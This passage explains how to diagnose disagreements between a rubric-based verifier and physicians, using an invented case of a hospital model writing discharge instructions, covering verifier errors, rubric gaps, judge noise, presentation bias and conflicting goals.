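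Later outcomes can help separate these explanations. If safety scores predict which patients come to harm and preferences predict which patients understand the advice, both signals are valid and the developer has to decide how much weight to give each goal. If preferences predict nothing that matters to patients, the case for using them is much weaker.

### An invented case

Suppose a hospital trains a model to write instructions for patients who are going home. A verifier applies a rubric to 400 sets of instructions, and a physician gives an overall verdict on each. Both accept 230 and both reject 60, while the verifier alone accepts 90 and the physician alone accepts 20. They agree on 72.5% of the sets, but the verifier accepts 70 more than the physician, an imbalance of 17.5%, so the hospital investigates the 110 disagreements. Some may have more than one cause, but the hospital counts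 each under the first cause it finds.

A stronger model from another family regrades all 400 sets to check the verifier. Its verdicts match the physician's on 33 of the disputed sets and the original verdicts on all the undisputed ones. The old verifier had often counted any mention of a follow-up appointment as advice on when to seek urgent help, so the hospital replaces it.

Of the remaining 77 sets, judges without the rubric reject 28 that the new verifier accepts. In each case, the physician comments that the instructions don't list which old medicines to stop taking. The hospital adds this omission to the rubric's criteria as a blocker and confirms on new outputs that the revised rubric matches physicians' verdicts more closely.

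**Noise.** Two more physicians judge the other 49 sets blind, along with some undisputed sets and 20 sets that nurses wrote and the hospital already uses successfully. The majority of the three physicians agrees with the verifier on 27 of the 49. Individual physicians reject up to four of the nurses' sets, but the majority rejects only one. From then on, the hospital uses the majority verdict of three physicians.

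To test whether irrelevant features such as layout affect physicians' judgments, an editor makes a plain version and a polished version of each of the 22 sets still in dispute, using the same words in both. Separate panels of physicians judge the two versions. For 10 sets, the panels accept the polished version and reject the plain one. The hospital then starts showing physicians every set in the same plain layout.

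**Different goals.** In the last 12 cases, the physicians want the instructions to include test results, which the rubric doesn't require. The hospital randomly assigns patients to instructions with or without the results and follows them for a month. Patients remember their medicines better when the results are left out, but family doctors call the hospital less often when they are included. The rubric and the physicians are each right for a different reader. The hospital decides to keep the instructions short and have the model put the results in a separate letter to the family doctor, with its own rubric.
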